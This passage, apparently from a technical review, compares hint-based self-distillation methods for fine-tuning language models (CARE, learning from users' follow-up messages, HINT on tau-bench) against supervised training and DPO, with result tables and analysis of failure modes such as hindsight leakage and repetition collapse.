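Hints do not remove a hindsight leak, however, so the limits on the repair text are still necessary. With a flexible model and the full divergence, the loss at each position is lowest when p_t equals the average of q_t over all the hints that accompany the same input. If the food was ready in some hints and still cooking in others, the model learns to make the two claims in those proportions, just as it would by imitating the reviewers.

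Training with corrections as hints can also teach the model the corrector's style. The hint includes GPT-5.6-Sol's repair, so the hinted copy may give more probability to the repair's phrases. The effect is probably weaker than in DPO, because the hinted copy still writes mostly in the model's own style, but Jiang and colleagues did not measure it.

### Three ways to train on 280 repairs

Jiang and colleagues compared self-distillation with supervised training and DPO. All three started from the fourth updated version of Keeta's model and used the same 280 repairs and training budget. The test consisted of 559 cases, each with a simulated customer and order system. To pass a case, the model had to take the required steps, avoid prohibited ones and leave the order in the right state, so merely claiming to have issued a refund did not count. The inspector then searched the same conversations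 for bad replies.

| Training | Simulated cases passed | Confirmed bad cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.17% | 4.11% |
| Supervised on the repairs | No usable model | – |
| DPO | 15.1% | 1.88% |
| Self-distillation | 94.1% | 1.97% |

After supervised training, the model produced tool calls without stopping, so the researchers ended its test after one case. After DPO, the model passed customers to human staff in its first turn. These short conversations contained few replies to criticize, so the rate of bad cases fell by more than half. A developer who watched only that rate would have approved the model. CARE averages the pass rate with the share of cases in which the inspector confirmed no failure. DPO scored 56.61 on this measure, against 96.07 for self-distillation.

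Jiang and colleagues attribute the failures of supervised training and DPO to training on fixed texts with too little data. Both methods have to fit every token of a few hundred texts, and nothing keeps the model's behaviour stable elsewhere. The same supervised loss had worked well in the model's first round of training, on a dataset about fifty times larger. This explanation involves no spurious cue, and the failure of supervised training favours it, because supervised training has no rejected response and so no difference between chosen and rejected responses to exploit.

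DPO could still have failed because it learned a shortcut. Suppose 20% of the repairs pass the customer to staff and only 5% of the faulty replies do. The odds ratio is 4.75, and with β = 0.1 the DPO optimum raises it to the tenth power, about 6 million, so nearly every customer would go to staff. Jiang and colleagues typically kept at most two repairs for each recurring situation involving repeated requests for a handover, but they do not report how many of the 280 repairs end in a handover.

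Likelihood displacement is another possible cause, because the repairs are small edits and the lost probability may have gone to a handover that appeared in none of the pairs. Tracking the probability of the preferred responses during training would help test this.

The comparison does not distinguish between these explanations because the three methods differ in several ways at once. Only self-distillation used the diagnosis, but it also trained on new samples from the model, took its target wording from the model, and kept the model close to a frozen copy of itself. Running DPO with preferred responses that the model wrote with the hint would show how much of the damage came from GPT-5.6-Sol's wording. Adding ordinary successful chats to the training data would test whether the problem was simply that nothing in training preserved the model's other behaviour. Stephan and colleagues greatly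 reduced unwanted changes on unrelated prompts by adding such examples.

The methods were also not tuned equally. Jiang and colleagues tried four versions of the self-distillation loss and deployed the best one, but they report only one DPO run and do not give its β. Choosing the best version does not explain the gap, since the worst version of self-distillation passed 90.9% of the cases. But a less aggressive DPO run might have scored higher. A collapse to 15.1% on 280 pairs is a common sign of training too hard, so one setting cannot show that DPO fails on such data in general.

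Keeta deployed the self-distilled model. The bad-case rate fell from 6.42% before the first round of repairs to 1.97% after the fifth, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4, which the in-house model was meant to replace. The same inspection procedure identified the failures used for training and measured the result, so part of the gain may reflect a better fit to the inspector's standards. Customer ratings are a more independent check. The share with four or five stars was 1.73 percentage points higher than for GPT-5.4 over the same period, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.47).

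### Learning from the user's next message

A hint does not have to contain a corrected answer. In chat, the user's next message often shows what was wrong with the last reply. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) uses that message as the hint, so no one has to write a correction or build a preference pair.

They compute the probability of each token in the model's reply y twice, once with the original conversation x and once with the user's next message o added to the prompt. The training signal for token i is the log-ratio

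A_i = log π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) − log π(y_i | x, y_<i)

where y_<i is the part of the reply before that token. Training makes tokens with a positive A_i more likely and tokens with a negative A_i less likely. For instance, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains. With the complaint in the prompt, the words after "YES" become less likely, so training discourages them.

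On average over the model's own samples, this update is the same as minimizing

L = Σ_i KL( π(· | x, y_<i) ‖ π(· | x, o, y_<i) )

with the second distribution held fixed during each step. The divergence runs in the opposite direction from the one in CARE. It penalizes the model for giving probability to tokens that the hinted copy finds unlikely, whereas CARE's version penalizes it for giving too little probability to tokens that the hinted copy favours.

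Both terms in A_i refer to the same text, so a stylistic habit cancels out unless the user's message changes its probability. This avoids comparing text from two authors, which causes most of the problems in corrected pairs.

The method depends on how the prompt presents the user's message. By Bayes' rule, a strict conditional probability would satisfy

π(y | x, o) / π(y | x) = P(o | x, y) / P(o | x)

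A complaint is more likely after a bad answer than after a good one, so the strict ratio would reward the answer that provoked the complaint. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this by labelling the message as a future one and telling the model to use it as guidance for its answer. The quality of the signal therefore depends on how well the model can treat a complaint as advice.

They trained four models on 14,000 real conversations, which contained about 50,000 replies with a next message. The conversations came from WildFeedback, a selection from WildChat in which users had expressed some kind of feedback. These are the results for two of the models:

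| Test | Qwen3-4B, before | Qwen3-4B, after | Qwen3-8B, before | Qwen3-8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 37.9 | 46.1 | 49.3 | 51.9 |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 81.9 | 83.2 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| Arena-Hard, mathematics and coding | 9.0 | 7.8 | 14.0 | 15.5 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 8.0 | 7.9 | 13.7 | 16.2 |

The other two models, from the Olmo 3 family, improved only slightly. Qwen3-8B still gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 when trained on randomly chosen WildChat conversations instead of the selected ones, but it lost 0.6 points on mathematics and coding. Supervised training on the logged replies lowered Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval 2 score from 37.9 to 18.9, so the gains did not come from imitating those replies.

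GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote the logged replies, so this training is off-policy. Correcting for this exactly would require those models' token probabilities, which the datasets do not contain, and Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their objective is biased as a result. Rescoring an old reply with the current model updates the training signal, but Song and Zheng point out that it does not change the situations in which the model receives that signal.

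In tests with simulated users, Qwen3-4B wrote its own replies and learned from the users' responses. After 50 exchanges with a user who wanted short, casual answers, a judge preferred its answers to the original model's more than 85% of the time. When the user's preferences reversed after 250 exchanges, the model's behaviour soon reversed too.

A follow-up message can also contain a hindsight leak. In one of the paper's examples, a user asked for a more formal version of an email, and the words "Quick", "Hey" and "Just" in the draft received strongly negative scores. The model could not have known that this user wanted formality. Learning that preference is the purpose of the training if the model serves only this user, but a model that serves everyone learns an average of what different users asked for afterwards, and some of them will have wanted a casual email.

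Users can also steer the model toward harmful behaviour. Liu, Zhang and Choi found users praising models for answering inappropriate requests, and the log-ratio does not distinguish that praise from any other. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn of this risk and suggest adding principles to the prompt that contains the user's message. In the 12 or so examples they display, unrelated messages did less harm, with scores close to zero.

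### Hints that lead the copy astray

Training with a very informative hint can make the model worse. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight*, trained Qwen3-4B on τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test in which the model uses tools to change orders. When the hint was another model's complete successful conversation for the same task, the success rate fell from 27.2% to 22.5%, and a larger Qwen model's rate fell from 33.6% to 26.1%. The copy of the model that saw the hint rewarded steps that matched the successful conversation, including steps that made no sense after the model's own earlier steps.

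Their alternative, HINT, has the model read its own finished conversation and write a short diagnosis of each turn. A copy of the model then receives the diagnosis as a hint, along with the tool's immediate reply and the final outcome, but none of the later steps. This raised the success rate to 34.9%. A standard reinforcement-learning method reached 33.2% using eight attempts at each task, while HINT used one.

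In one conversation, the model invented a customer's name and searched for it, and the tool returned an error saying no such user existed. Training focused on the invented name when the hint was only the tool's reply, but with the diagnosis it focused on the choice of tool, because the model should have asked the customer first. Across all turns where the model chose the wrong tool, the diagnosis raised the share of the training signal on the tool's name from 2.2% to 37.6%.

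Supervised training on the corrected actions in the same diagnoses reached 29.1%, well below HINT but slightly above the untrained model. As in CARE, training on fixed texts used the information less effectively, but here it did not cause a collapse.

A diagnosis can still contain hindsight knowledge. One of the researchers checked 75 diagnoses by hand and judged 17% to be wrong and another 15% to contain no useful advice. One recurring fault, which Liu and colleagues also call hindsight leakage, was citing information that became available only in later turns. HINT has no independent verifier to reject such hints. A wrong hint affects the training signal for one turn, but the model isn't trained to copy the hint's text, which may be why the method works despite so many errors.

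The hinted copy may also fail to use a correct hint. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, measured how well the hinted copy itself performed on τ-bench. When the hint was the tool's reply, the hinted copy succeeded in 30.1% of tasks and the model it trained in 29.4%, so the model could learn almost nothing from the copy. When the researchers also trained the model to predict what the tools would return, the hinted copy's success rate rose to 46.7% and the trained model's to 38.7%. The best hinted copy succeeded in 49.1% of tasks but produced a weaker model (36.5%), so a developer cannot choose a hint just by checking how well the copy performs with it.

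Guo and colleagues report the same drop to 22.5% with fuller hints, and the same scores of 27.2% and 30.4% for two other settings. The two papers describe their success measures differently, but the figures match too closely to count as an independent replication.

Sometimes the content of the hint hardly matters. In Yu and Gorlla (2026), in *How Much Does the Hint Matter?*, the task was financial arithmetic that depends on accounting conventions. GPT-OSS-20B found the first wrong step in its own failed solution, with the right answer available, and wrote a critique of it. Training started just before that step and covered the next 100 tokens. The table gives average accuracy on 238 test problems:

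| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 69.2% |
| Supervised on reference solutions | 62.5% |
| Self-distillation, full solution as hint | 70.4% |
| Self-distillation, specific critique as hint | 72.2% |
| Self-distillation, "Your mistake is conceptual" as hint | 72.5% |

Yu and Gorlla conclude that most of the gain came from where they applied the training, not from the content of the critique. The dataset was small, with about 25 usable problems per round, and the 95% intervals extend about two points either side of most averages. Even with the vague hint, the model had some information about the mistake, because the preceding instruction told it that the original solution had gone wrong at the next step and that it should silently correct the error. Knowing where the mistake was could be enough for a model that already knows the accounting convention but had failed to apply it.

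This raises the possibility that much of the benefit CARE credits to the repair comes from cutting the conversation at the first wrong decision. A vague hint would also be better than a written correction in that it contains neither the corrector's style nor any later facts. It should be enough when the model already knows that it must not go beyond the tool's output, but it cannot supply a fact or rule that the model has never learned.

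The hinted copy's judgement can also fail on text that it would almost never write. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, using a separate teacher model, Qwen3-4B, to score a smaller student's answers to mathematics problems. After training, 99.4% of the student's answers reached the length limit and 38% contained severe repetition. Of the teacher's own answers, 2.1% reached the limit and none contained severe repetition.

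The fault was visible before training. When Cui and colleagues ranked the untrained student's answers by the teacher's score, the highest-ranked ones tended to be long, repetitive and wrong. This is probably because the teacher gives a high probability to each token in a repeating passage, which is easy to predict from the text before it. Training then made such answers more common, while the loss settled as smoothly as in a successful run. The danger may be smaller with a hinted copy, which starts out much closer to the model it trains than this teacher was to its student, but the hinted copy also scores text without having to write it.

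Even in the successful runs, which used two other teachers, the student learned to solve no new problems. Its accuracy on single attempts rose substantially, but Cui and colleagues found that the untrained student could already solve every problem the trained one solved if it had up to 1,024 attempts. This kind of training may therefore be slow to teach the new facts or reasoning in a correction. Song and Zheng explain that when training scores only the token the student sampled, it barely raises the probability of an alternative the student almost never chooses. CARE's loss includes the hinted copy's 32 most likely tokens, so it can raise that probability directly, but only at points that the model's own replies reach.

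Cui and colleagues reduced the collapse by ignoring every answer that hit the length limit. This left about 10% of the samples for training, but average accuracy on four mathematics tests still rose from 10.2% to 13.2%. Supervised training on fixed texts beforehand worked better, reaching 16.4%, partly because the student started out stronger. A developer who used corrections for this supervised training would again be training the model to imitate whoever wrote them, at least in the first stage.
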